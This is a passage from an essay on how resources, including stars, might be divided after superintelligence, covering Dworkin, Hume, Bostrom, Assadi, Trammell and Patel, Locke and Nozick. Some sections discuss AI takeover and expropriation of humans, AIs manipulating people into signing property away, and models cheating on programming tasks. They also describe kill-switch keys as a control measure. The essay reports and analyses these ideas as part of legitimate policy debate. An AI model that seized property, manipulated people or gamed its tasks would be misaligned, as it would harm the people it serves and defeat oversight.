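In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also rejected equalising welfare. If shares had to bring everyone to the same level of satisfaction, a person who developed a taste for champagne would be entitled to more than one who was happy with water. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review, explains that Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". They could differ because people choose to save or to work in more profitable ways, but not because of differences in natural ability.

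His model is an auction among people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island, where any rescue is likely to be many years away:

1. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to bid with. Nobody wants clamshells for their own sake.
2. The auctioneer lists everything on the island, except the people themselves, as separate lots. Anyone may ask to divide a lot, for instance to bid on half a field.
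3. The auctioneer proposes a price for every lot and checks whether each has exactly one buyer. If not, she adjusts the prices and tries again until everything sells.
4. People may still change their bids or propose new lots. The auction ends when nobody wants to.

The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, which means that nobody would trade their bundle of goods for anyone else's. The test does not concern the emotion of envy, according to course notes from Pomona College. Everyone had the same number of clamshells, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bid for it.

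Identical bundles would also pass the envy test, so passing it isn't enough to make a division fair. Dworkin imagines someone trading all the island's resources for plovers' eggs and old claret, then dividing these equally. Nobody would envy anyone else, but a person who hated both would have good reason to complain. An auction lets that person's preferences help determine the lots and their prices. A second set of notes, Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, explains why Dworkin thought a market essential to defining equal shares. The value of what one person takes should reflect how much others lose by going without it, and the bidding reveals that loss.

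### Equal budgets and unequal bundles

Economists call the outcome of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of a price for each good and a bundle of goods for each person. Everyone has the same budget, each person gets the best bundle they can buy with it, and the bundles together use up exactly what is available. Nobody envies another person's bundle, because they could have bought it with their own budget. Under standard assumptions, the outcome is also Pareto efficient.

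Suppose Ana and Ben now have two goods to divide, 100 units of sunlight and 40 hectares of land, and each gets 100 tokens. Ana mainly wants light for computing, and Ben mainly wants land for his forest. Their satisfaction follows these formulas, where s is sunlight and l is land:

- Ana: s^0.9 × l^0.1
- Ben: s^0.3 × l^0.7

With formulas of this kind, the fraction of a budget that a person spends on each good equals that good's exponent. Ana spends 90 tokens on light and 10 on land, while Ben spends 30 on light and 70 on land. Together they spend 120 tokens on light, so it costs 1.2 tokens a unit, and 80 on land, which costs 2 tokens a hectare. Ana gets 75 units of light and 5 hectares, and Ben gets 25 units and 35 hectares.

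| Bundle | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's (75 light, 5 land) | 57 | 11 |
| Ben's (25 light, 35 land) | 26 | 32 |
| Half of everything (50 light, 20 land) | 46 | 26 |

Ana gets three times as much light as Ben and a seventh as much land, but each prefers their own bundle to the other's and to half of everything. The numbers only compare bundles for the same person, not Ana's happiness with Ben's. If sunlight were the only good, equal budgets would give them 50 units each.

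The example also partly answers the question of what should be equal about equal shares. Dividing resources equally by mass would treat a tonne of hydrogen in a remote galaxy like a tonne of platinum near Earth, and dividing them equally by area would treat desert like farmland. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown accepts that the principle of equal natural-resource shares lacks force until its supporters can compare the value of different bundles, and argues that a suitable theory can do so. Auction prices are one way to make the comparison.

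However, prices depend on other people's tastes. If Ben wanted the same things as Ana, light would cost 1.8 tokens a unit and she would get only 50 units. Dworkin's defence of the higher price is that her computing now deprives someone else of more. But Ana did not choose her neighbour, and people with unusual wishes will do better in the auction than people with common ones.

If a regime auctioned galaxies on its first day, nobody would yet know what most of them were good for, so prices would partly reflect guesses. A bidder with better AI advice could get much more for the same number of tokens. For equal budgets to give people equal shares, everyone would also need nearly equal access to advice.

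### Unequal needs

If everyone gets the same number of tokens, people who are ill or disabled can still be worse off than others. Someone who has to spend half their tokens on medical equipment could reasonably envy a healthy person, if the comparison includes health. To address this, Dworkin asks how much insurance against handicap the average person would buy if everyone faced the same risk and nobody knew who would be unlucky. The community then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who have the handicap.

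Suppose 100 people have 100 tokens each, and 10 of them have a serious disability. If each person had faced a one-in-ten risk, the average person might have paid a premium of 20 tokens for a benefit of 200. Collecting 20 from everybody raises 2,000, enough to pay the benefit to all 10. Those 10 end up with 280 tokens each, and the other 90 have 80 each.

Dworkin's insurance scheme may not make disabled people as well off as everyone else. A person choosing insurance would not spend everything on cover, because that would leave too little to enjoy if they stayed healthy. Dworkin therefore limits compensation to the cover people would have thought worth buying, while Otsuka aims for equal opportunity for welfare.

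Dworkin also left people's labour out of the auction. If the islanders could bid for one another's working time, a gifted surgeon would have to pay a high price for her own free afternoons, and Dworkin thought this would enslave talented people. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and argues that leaving labour out creates an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians cannot justify. In a boundary-enforcing regime, the boundary around each person's body would presumably keep labour out of the auction anyway.

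### Shares on top of unequal holdings

Dworkin's castaways arrive with nothing, but people in a real regime would start with very unequal wealth. Suppose Ana already owns 60 credits' worth of goods, Ben owns nothing, and the enforcer has 100 credits' worth of newly available resources to hand out. If it ignores what they already own, it gives each 50, and Ana ends with 110 and Ben with 50. If it equalizes their totals, it gives Ana 20 and Ben 80, and both end with 80. People can reasonably call either division equal shares.

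Levelling becomes harder when people benefit differently from the same thing. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) studies how to divide indivisible items among people who start at different levels of welfare. Its version of the envy test has each person compare their own total welfare with the other person's starting level plus the value they themselves would get from the other's items. Because the items are indivisible, the test ignores one item in the other person's bundle.

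Their smallest example has four identical items, which could be space habitats. Ana starts at 10 and gains 10 from each habitat. Ben starts at 1 and gains 3 from each. If they get two each, Ben reaches 7 and compares this with 13, which is Ana's starting level plus one of her two habitats at his valuation. If Ben gets three and Ana one, he has no complaint, but Ana has 20 and compares this with 21, which is Ben's starting level plus two of his three habitats at her valuation. Giving Ben all four strengthens her complaint, and giving him fewer than two strengthens his, so every complete division fails the test.

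Cutting the habitats into smaller pieces would not help. The starting gap of 9 is worth three habitats to Ben but less than one to Ana, so they disagree about how much habitat would close it. Boehmer and Kreisel also prove that deciding whether a fair complete division exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

They therefore propose a weaker standard that a complete division can always meet. People take turns choosing items, but only those who start at the lowest level choose at first. Each other person joins once everyone already choosing has caught up with that person's starting level. This is a practical way to put the worst off first, but people's starting levels must be known and comparable. An enforcer could meet that requirement more easily by counting credits than by comparing welfare.

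The choice between these methods matters less if the new resources are large enough. When everyone's share is worth a million credits, Ana's extra 60 barely affects her total. The choice would still matter if those 60 credits were the value of her title to the valley where she and Ben grew up, because no share of the asteroid belt could replace the valley.

### Makers and investors

AI companies and their investors can object that without them there would be no superintelligence to open up the asteroids. Left-libertarians can grant that this work deserves a return. Otsuka describes a woman whose only income is clothing she weaves from her own hair. A tax on the clothes would infringe her self-ownership, since they came entirely from her. A farmer's harvest also depends on land she did not make, and she may own the land only if she shares some of what she grows. A data centre resembles the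 farm. Its builders can claim the value their work added, but they owe others for the energy and minerals if they use more than their share.

Investors also point out that people build less when they expect to keep less. This is a good reason to be careful about taxing data centres. It is a much weaker objection to dividing the value of untouched resources, such as galaxies, because taxing them does not reduce the supply. Henry George wanted to tax land for the same reason.

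How much the makers would keep depends on how much more they can make from a resource than others can. In the asteroid example, Ana kept 40 credits beyond her own equal share of the price because she could make 100 from an asteroid worth only 60 to the next bidder. If everyone could use equally good AI, the next bidder would offer close to 100, and nearly all the value would go into the common pot. Left-libertarians also disagree about whether to equalise only the present value of unimproved resources or also the value of opportunities to improve them. For a galaxy that self-copying machines could turn into compute with little effort, these opportunities would make up nearly all of the value.

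### Sharing compute and capital

Current proposals for sharing the gains from AI use parts of this reasoning, though they are meant for economies much closer to today's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested universal basic compute. *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, describes this as giving everyone access to a portion of a powerful AI system, which they could use, sell or donate. Altman thinks this could be worth more than cash because it gives people a stake in what AI produces. Berggruen and Gardels say it remains to be seen how anyone would apportion it in practice.

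Their own proposal, universal basic capital, gives people investments instead of a regular payment, usually through a wealth fund in which every citizen has an account. They point out that the richest 10 percent of Americans owned 93 percent of the country's equity by 2024, and argue that a basic income would leave this concentration in place. The money for the accounts could come from workers and employers, public budgets, natural resources or taxes on technology companies. Alaska's dividend is the closest of their examples to left-libertarianism, because it pays residents from the proceeds of oil, which nobody made.

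The sums can be small. One plan for California would impose a 1 percent tax on the revenue large companies earn in the state from activities that depend on personal data. It would have raised an estimated $434 million a year on 2021 figures, or roughly $14 per adult. Berggruen and Gardels say the amount would be much higher now. A contribution-based fund also gives more to people who earn more, so everyone has an account but the amounts are unequal.

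OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The Decoder reports that it would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and invest in diversified, long-term assets, including AI companies and the wider economy. According to Moneywise, this would include people with no investments of their own, and policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to fund it initially. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and build on these ideas in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

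| Proposal | What it gives everyone | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | A portion of an AI system's capacity | Ownership of the system, its data centres and its power supply |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A stake in AI companies and other assets | Shares outside the fund and other private wealth |
| Universal basic capital | An account or stake in invested capital | Existing fortunes and unequal private savings |

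The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which discusses a *Financial Times* report, also describes Altman's idea of putting 5 percent of OpenAI into a fund that pays dividends to the government and citizens, with other leading AI companies doing the same. If 300 million people divided that stake equally, each would hold one six-billionth of the company. Yudkowsky imagined each person getting the same fraction of the Solar System, but he was dividing all of it, while existing shareholders would keep 95 percent of OpenAI.

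None of these schemes divides the asteroids or galaxies, though the claim that nobody made a resource is strongest for them. The schemes also raise the question of what form an equal share should take. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares such proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. A basic income gives citizens little control, because they depend on the state to keep paying. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state a shareholder's powers, and universal basic capital lets citizens vote their own shares. The proposal that gives citizens the most control would have each of them own machines fitted with a shutdown switch. Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly, so payments might continue without such control.

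If the initial division gave Ana a power station, an enforcer would protect it like anyone else's property, and she would not need a switch to defend it. A yearly payment would be less secure if the enforcer recognised only property and consent. Unless the initial division included a right to the payment, the enforcer would treat any attempt to collect it from an unwilling owner as theft.

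## Keeping existing holdings

A regime could let people keep whatever they legally own on the day it begins. Ana would keep her power station, Ben would keep his forest, and someone who owned nothing would get protection for their body and little else. The best argument for this rule is more about peace than fairness, since people mostly know who owns what already and have made plans that depend on it.

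### Hume on stable possession

David Hume gave the classic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He imagined people who have just agreed to form a society and must now decide who will own what. The "most natural expedient", he thought, is for everyone to keep what they already have. In a passage that Liberty Fund reproduces, he explains that goods are the main source of quarrels because they pass easily from one person to another, so people agree to make their possessions as secure as they can.

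Hume defended stable property rules without claiming that owners deserve what they have. He admitted that these rules depend a great deal on chance and that people and possessions often suit each other badly, which he called a "grand inconvenience". But he thought that letting everyone seize whatever they judged right for themselves would destroy society. He therefore held that property should stay with its owner unless the owner agrees to transfer it, which is very close to the rule that a boundary-enforcing regime applies.

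Existing titles are also easy to find. People can check who owns a piece of land in a registry the same day, and each party to a dispute can see what the other expects. Creating equal shares requires valuing every asteroid and valley, and supporters of equal shares still disagree about whether to count disabilities or existing wealth. If a government takes one group's property, all other owners learn that their property could be taken too, which gives them a reason to hide wealth, move it abroad or fight.

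However, property registers omit some entitlements and obligations. A retired teacher may live on a state pension that she cannot sell and that future taxpayers will fund. If the enforcer counts only property as a holding, she loses her income on the first day. A factory owner has always held his factory subject to tax, so if the enforcer protects it from tax collectors as well as thieves, he ends up with more than he had before. To leave everyone's position as it was, the designers would have to preserve the pension and the tax along with the factory.

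### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the whole economy. The plan relies on existing property norms. One or more companies would build AGI, people all over the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate the companies but give up some of its power to seize them.

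His most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". Anyone could buy its basic shares. Shares with more votes might go only to founders, or to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country.

The plan depends on protection from expropriation. A rival government that expects Washington to confiscate its shares has little reason to buy them, and would do better to build its own AGI or sabotage the American one. Bostrom expects wide ownership to provide some of this protection. Politicians and wealthy families who hold shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, especially one that might undermine the property rights that protect the rest of their wealth.

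Bostrom doubts that this would be enough by itself. An AGI company could make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs, so it would be a tempting target for expropriation. He therefore suggests that governments pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries.

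A more unusual safeguard would give foreign countries cryptographic keys. American data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send messages, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but five could not.

Bostrom also argues that the model is comparatively fair, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.89 for global wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the global figure would be about 0.96, because about 96 percent of people would have no stake.

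By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than American nationalisation, though giving everyone on Earth an equal stake would bring the figure to 0. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements are conceivable, but doubts that the people who now hold power would agree to them or that anyone could set them up in time.

Bostrom intends the open investment model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. But he also hopes it will shape the starting conditions for what follows. An enforcer that began by protecting existing holdings would make the company's list of shareholders permanent, even though Bostrom recommended the model partly because it could be put in place quickly.

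### Whether powerful AIs would respect property

Bostrom's safeguards are meant to restrain governments. *The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) argues that AIs powerful enough to take everything from humans might have good reason not to.

Assadi begins with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. They refrain partly out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property rights everywhere, and people stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds.

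His historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the collapse expropriation caused.

Assadi applies the same reasoning to AIs that own property. If a coalition of them robbed humanity, each member would have to wonder whether the others would rob it next. Secure property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. It could therefore protect humans even if the AIs had no affection for them and no use for their labour.

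AIs might settle on a different focal point, such as property rights only for AIs, or only for those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Assadi replies that organisations of very unequal sophistication usually respect each other's property when they share a legal system. Amazon, for example, does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. He concedes that total expropriation may have benefited the colonists in nineteenth-century Tasmania, who suddenly encountered a much weaker society that had no authorities to negotiate with. He therefore thinks human property is safer if AIs join the economy gradually.

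The argument fails if one AI surpasses everyone else, because it would have nobody to fear. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI systems improved their own software fast enough, and in January 2026 he put the chance of such rapid improvement at 5 to 10 percent. A boundary-enforcing regime would create this situation on purpose, since its enforcer has to be stronger than everyone it polices. Other AIs might want an enforcer that protects property, for Assadi's reasons, but those reasons would not restrain the enforcer once it was in place. It would respect property only if its designers had given it that aim.

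An enforcer also weakens the claim that one expropriation encourages another, because it could redistribute everything once and then protect the result so reliably that nobody would have to fear a second round. The argument for keeping existing holdings is therefore strongest before the regime begins, when its defenders can reply that owners who expect the enforcer to ruin them will try to stop or capture the project to build it.

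*On owning galaxies* (2026), a forum post, is more pessimistic about property rights, which it describes as entries in government databases that last only while someone with enough force upholds them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. It argues that even an AI that nominally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away, and that an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

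Replying in a comment on the post, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people want, would leave nobody with anything. But he pointed out that AI companies train models to follow a written specification, which tells them to do things like serve users well and obey the law. The companies are not trying to build systems that redistribute wealth according to the systems' own idea of the good. If a model became superintelligent while still following its specification, money and titles might survive, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Alexander presented this as one possible future.

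Another commenter objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that no existing alignment method works reliably in every situation, and that if humanity survives, it will be because someone has found one that does. He saw no reason to think following a specification was less likely than the alternatives to be that method.

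In Alexander's scenario, ownership depends on what the specification contains and who can change it. Alexander asks whether a chief executive who had secretly aligned an AI to himself would resign because the board had a legal right to remove him. An ordinary shareholder would be in a much weaker position than the board. Existing holdings would survive only if the people who wrote the enforcer's instructions chose to include them.

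### Wealth after machines replace labour

Even if the enforcer protected existing holdings, their relative sizes would change. Thomas Piketty claims that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from this claim in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), which examines how wealth might change in an automated economy. They argue that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

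Until now, capital (everything productive except labour) has required workers. As the rich accumulate capital, each additional unit earns less because there are fewer workers per unit, while wages rise because each worker has more capital to use. This has limited the inequality that capital accumulation produces. In rich countries, capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of all income. If robots can do all the work, adding robots no longer requires adding workers, and the share of income going to the robots' owners rises towards 100 percent.

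Inequality would then be very high even if it stopped growing. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95, when the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For inequality to keep growing, several conditions have to hold:

- Machines can produce everything people value, or close substitutes, without human labour.
- Some people persistently save more than others, or the rich keep earning higher returns.
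- No wars, spendthrift heirs or other shocks break up large fortunes.
- Governments do not tax capital heavily and progressively.

Differences in saving alone can make wealth very unequal. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and earn 10 percent a year. Ana reinvests everything she earns, and Ben reinvests half and spends the rest. After a century, Ana is about 105 times as rich as Ben. An equal initial division would not prevent this, and keeping existing holdings also gives some people a head start.

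The kind of property people own also matters. For the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually a stake in their own home. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation, because nobody needs it to build robots or run data centres. Shares in companies should return much more, but 42 percent of Americans had none in 2022. About a quarter have no wealth, or have debts larger than their assets. An enforcer could fully protect all of this property, and most of its owners could still fall further behind.

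If the conditions hold, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic, so the main dispute is over whether they will. The argument also assumes that humans survive, keep control of their own decisions among far more capable minds, and continue to own the capital. A reader commenting on the essay disputes the last assumption, arguing that rapid change creates new forms of capital, which AIs will understand better than human investors do, so the human share could fall to almost nothing. If so, even the heirs of today's rich would not inherit the galaxies.

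Property titles would also have to hold at any scale, including whole galaxies, which would be difficult for institutions that have never operated beyond Earth. A boundary-enforcing regime is the most plausible way to meet this condition. If it protected existing holdings and allowed no taxes, it would also prevent most of the shocks and all of the redistribution that might otherwise limit inequality.

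Trammell and Patel think a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme wealth inequality. They later clarified that a consumption tax could also equalise what people have left to spend. In a boundary-enforcing regime, either tax would have to be part of the initial division.

They also suggest that people whose labour is worthless might keep some political power because they could still cause a lot of damage. But an enforcer that worked as intended would prevent that damage, so people without property would lose that leverage too.

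### Holdings that began in injustice

Even Nozick, who opposed nearly all redistribution, thought people could possess things they were not entitled to. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that a holding is just only if its owner acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or received it fairly from someone who was entitled to it. If its history includes theft, fraud or conquest, his principle of rectification calls for moving holdings toward what people would probably own today if the injustice had never happened.

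In his essay, Assadi argues that expropriating the Cherokees, who had treaties with the federal government, was a mistake that harmed the United States, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made the Indian Wars worse. This supports his view that seizure is bad policy. But the example is awkward for defenders of existing holdings, because today's titles to the land descend from that seizure. An enforcer that protected every title on its first day would protect those as well.

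Rectification is very hard to carry out. A superintelligence could read every surviving deed and treaty, but it would still have to guess what the Cherokees would have done with the land over two centuries. Different people would have met and had different children, so many of those now living would not exist. Nozick admitted he had no full theory of rectification, but he suggested a rough rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible, on the assumption that its members are the most likely to descend from victims. This could require a great deal of redistribution.

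Defenders of stability can appeal to prescription, the rule that long possession creates a title, which Hume included in his list. A family that bought its farm honestly 50 years ago has built a life there and wronged nobody. Most legal systems set time limits on old claims for similar reasons.

Prescription is harder to accept when the settlement is permanent. Under an ordinary government, descendants of people who lost their land can still campaign for compensation or persuade a legislature to return some of it. An enforcer that recognised only present titles would prevent both. The designers could reduce the problem by hearing claims before enforcement starts and compensating successful claimants with unowned resources, such as asteroids, so that current owners can keep their land. This might not satisfy claimants who want a particular piece of land back.

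### Dividing the stars by wealth

Existing property rights cover very little of what an initial division would have to assign. One way to extend them is to give everyone a share of space in proportion to their wealth. *If the stars were given out today* calculates the results from an estimate by the bank UBS that the world's wealth totaled about $450 trillion in 2022. The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars, so people would get one star for about every $4,500 they own. Elon Musk, whose fortune was $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars.

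| Net worth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Average stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |

If 8 billion people divided the same stars equally, each would get about 12. Only people with a net worth above about $56,000 would get more if the stars were divided by wealth. Everyone in the poorest group has less than that, as do most people in the next group, so at least three-quarters of humanity would do better with equal shares. Under the division by wealth, the poorest group would get about one star for every six people.

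The numbers are much larger if people can also settle other galaxies. With some 20 billion galaxies still within reach, each dollar would bring 4.4 million stars, and people in the poorest group would average about 3 billion stars each. The ratios between rich and poor would be the same.

Nobody owns a star today, and Trammell and Patel describe outer space as outside any country's jurisdiction. Musk's shares give him a claim on certain companies, so giving him a thousandth of the galaxy would be a new decision, and the case for stable possession does little to support it. Hardly anyone has made plans that depend on owning particular stars, and dividing them equally would give property owners on Earth no reason to fear losing their houses. Equal division is also at least as easy to see and agree on as division by wealth, which depends on the day's share prices. If Musk's fortune fell by a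 tenth the day before the division, he would receive about 10 million fewer stars.

A share in an AI company entitles its holder only to part of what the company lawfully acquires, and the initial division has to determine whether a company may acquire a star. Investors could object that they bought their shares expecting part of whatever AI would earn, including in space, but that expectation doesn't entitle them to more than the share does.

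A better argument for favouring the rich is that they might block any regime that didn't favour them, and an unequal peace is better than a war. This applies Bostrom's point about incentives to the division of stars. However, it supports giving people enough to win their cooperation, which need not be proportional to their wealth. For example, a poor country with nuclear weapons might be able to demand more than a billionaire.

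A regime could also protect existing titles on Earth and divide space by some other rule. This would keep most of the appeal of stability, since people's homes, savings and businesses are on Earth. Hume proposed present possession only for the moment when a society first establishes property. For things that nobody owned at that point, he proposed occupation, under which a star would belong to whoever took possession of it first.

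## Ownership by first use

Hume regarded occupation as a convention that helps people live in peace. John Locke had made the stronger claim in 1689 that a person who works on something unowned acquires a natural right to it, which others must respect even if they never agreed to it. On this view nobody owns a star yet, the first people to put one to use will own it, and an enforcer only has to find out who they are.

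### Locke's theory

Locke's *Second Treatise* starts from a puzzle. Locke believed that God gave the earth to humanity in common, so he had to explain how one person could come to own part of it without asking everyone else. His argument has three steps:

1. Each person owns their own body, and therefore their labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes their labour with it.
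3. The thing now has something of theirs in it, so nobody else may take it.

Locke gives the example of a man who gathers acorns under an oak and eats them. The acorns are plainly his by the time they nourish him, so Locke asks whether they became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, carried them home or picked them up. Locke concludes that it was when he picked them up, because if that had not made them his, nothing he did later could have. The man needed nobody's consent, and he would have starved if he had waited for all of humanity to agree.

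Locke argues that people acquire land in the same way, by tilling and planting it. They may not take more than they can use before its produce spoils, so if grass rots inside a man's fence, anyone else may take over the land. The proviso also requires them to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Locke compares a settler who does this to a man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves plenty for everyone else.

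The theory has advantages for a boundary-enforcing regime. Nobody has to value every asteroid or hand out shares, and the enforcer needs only a record of who did what and when. A settler two million light years away can acquire a home without waiting for Earth to reply. It also rewards effort. Locke estimated that labour accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products. He reasoned that someone who lives as well from ten farmed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind.

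### Doubts about mixing labour

Nozick shared Locke's belief in private property but was less confident in his argument that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars has mixed his labour with the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Building a fence does not settle the matter, since the builder has presumably worked only on the fence and the ground beneath it.

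Nozick also asks why someone who mixes something he owns with something unowned should gain the second thing instead of losing the first. If he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea and it spreads evenly, he certainly does not come to own the sea, and he has probably wasted his juice.

If labour creates ownership because it makes things more valuable, Nozick asked, why should the worker own the whole object and not just the added value? He thought nobody had devised a workable scheme for owning only the added value. He also wondered whether people who create things without effort have a weaker claim to them. This would matter a great deal in space, where a company that launches one self-copying probe might eventually obtain a thousand star systems, although its staff did no more work for the last system than for the first.

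Supporters of first use can give up the metaphor of mixing labor with resources and still defend the rule because it is simple and rewards people who use idle resources. But they must then justify the rule by its effects on everyone, including people who arrive late, and most of the dispute is about these latecomers.

### Nozick's proviso

Taken literally, the proviso can rule out all ownership when resources are finite. Suppose there are ten plots of land and eleven settlers. The tenth settler would take the last plot and leave the eleventh with nothing, so the tenth may not take it. The ninth plot is then the last one anyone may claim, so taking it would leave the tenth settler with nothing, and the ninth may not take it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier settler, so nobody may own any land.

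Nozick avoids this result by distinguishing two ways one person's claim can hurt another. The other person may lose the chance to own something, or may lose the use of something they could freely use before. A strict proviso counts both losses unless something makes up for them. Nozick prefers a weaker one that counts only the loss of use, and he compares people's position with what it would be if the thing had stayed in common use. Since private ownership encourages investment and experiment, he expects nearly everyone to be better off. He admits he has not fully worked out the right baseline.

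His proviso continues to apply after the first claim. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and nobody may get round this by buying all the water holes one at a time. If every other hole dries up through bad luck, the owner of the last one also loses the right to charge whatever they like. The owner of an island may not push a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

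These protections would do little to limit claims in space. Hardly anyone uses asteroids today except to observe them, so claiming one would leave almost nobody worse off than if it had stayed in common use. One company could therefore take the whole asteroid belt. But the proviso would stop the company from surrounding the Sun with collectors that left Earth in the dark, because people on Earth already use that light.

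### Cohen's enclosure

Cohen's *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985) describes libertarians as believing that people can become full owners of indefinitely unequal amounts of the world. Elsewhere, Cohen writes that they consider seizing such property the same kind of wrong as removing someone's arm, though perhaps a lesser one. Much therefore depends on whether the original taking was fair.

To test this, Cohen imagines two people who live off common land. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 10 credits a year from it. Ana then encloses all of it, organises the work better and hires Ben. She now has 20 left each year after paying him 11. But Ben could have enclosed the land himself, and then he would have had 20 and Ana 11.

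| Reading of the proviso | What Ben's 11 credits must match | May Ana enclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's: no worse off than under common use | 10 | Yes |
| Strict: no worse off for losing the chance to own | 20 | No |
| Literal: equally good land left over | No land is left | No |
| Equal shares: others receive their part of the land's competitive value | 15.5 | Yes, if she pays him 4.5 more |

The last row uses the rule Vallentyne proposed for natural resources. Being the owner is worth 9 credits more than being the employee, so Ana owes Ben half the difference, and both end up with 15.5 credits.

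On Nozick's reading, Ana may keep nearly all the gain just because she moved first. This would be true even if Ben were the better manager. Suppose that, as owner, he would have kept 25 credits and paid Ana 15. Together they would have had 40 credits instead of 31, but Ana's enclosure still satisfies Nozick's proviso because Ben's 11 is more than the 10 he had before. Cohen also complains that the proviso covers only material welfare. It leaves out the fact that Ben used to work as he chose and now takes orders from Ana.

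Otsuka gives an extreme case of the objection in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, a libertarian website. One person could claim all the land, so long as she hired everyone else at a wage that left them no worse off than before. If machines did the work, she could pay them the same amount without hiring them.

Under the strict and literal readings, however, Ben cannot enclose the land either, because Ana can make the same complaint against him. The land therefore stays common, and the two of them share 20 credits a year instead of 31. *Self Ownership World Ownership Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can satisfy the proviso, but defends Narveson's view that first users do not have to. On this view, if nobody owned the land, Ana took nothing from Ben, and he has no more claim to compensation than a runner who came second.

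This is consistent, but under such a rule one claimant could take everything within reach and owe nothing to anyone. *Locke and Nozick on the Justification of Property* describes a more moderate defence, that turning common resources into private ones usually advances other people's interests. Ben's extra credit supports this, but it doesn't explain why Ana should get ten times as much of the gain as he does. The equal-share reading is the most attractive of the four, because it removes most of the advantage of being first while still allowing the enclosure that makes both of them richer.

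### Spafford's stricter test

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that the proviso, properly understood, leaves almost all natural resources unowned. Spafford compares how well off each person is when everyone respects the claim with how well off they would be if the claimant had never existed. The claim must leave nobody worse off, whichever parts of it the owner later waives.

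The first condition is demanding. If someone claims a fishpond and stops people from overfishing it, most of them gain in the long run. But if one person only wants fish this month and would rather eat for free until the pond is empty, that person's loss is enough to defeat the claim.

The second condition rules out far more claims than the first. Suppose an explorer claims a waterfall, and a hiker wants to swim there every morning. The hiker doesn't know that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever, so a complete ban on swimming would be good for her. But the explorer could waive the ban for a single morning, and the hiker would then spoil the water and still miss every later swim. Ownership would give the explorer this power, so the claim fails even if the explorer never uses it.

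People can still own their bodies under this test. If Ana refuses to give Ben a kidney, he is no worse off than if she had never existed, because he could not have had her kidney then either. If she stands in the doorway of his office, her presence makes him worse off, so he may move her aside despite her right to her body.

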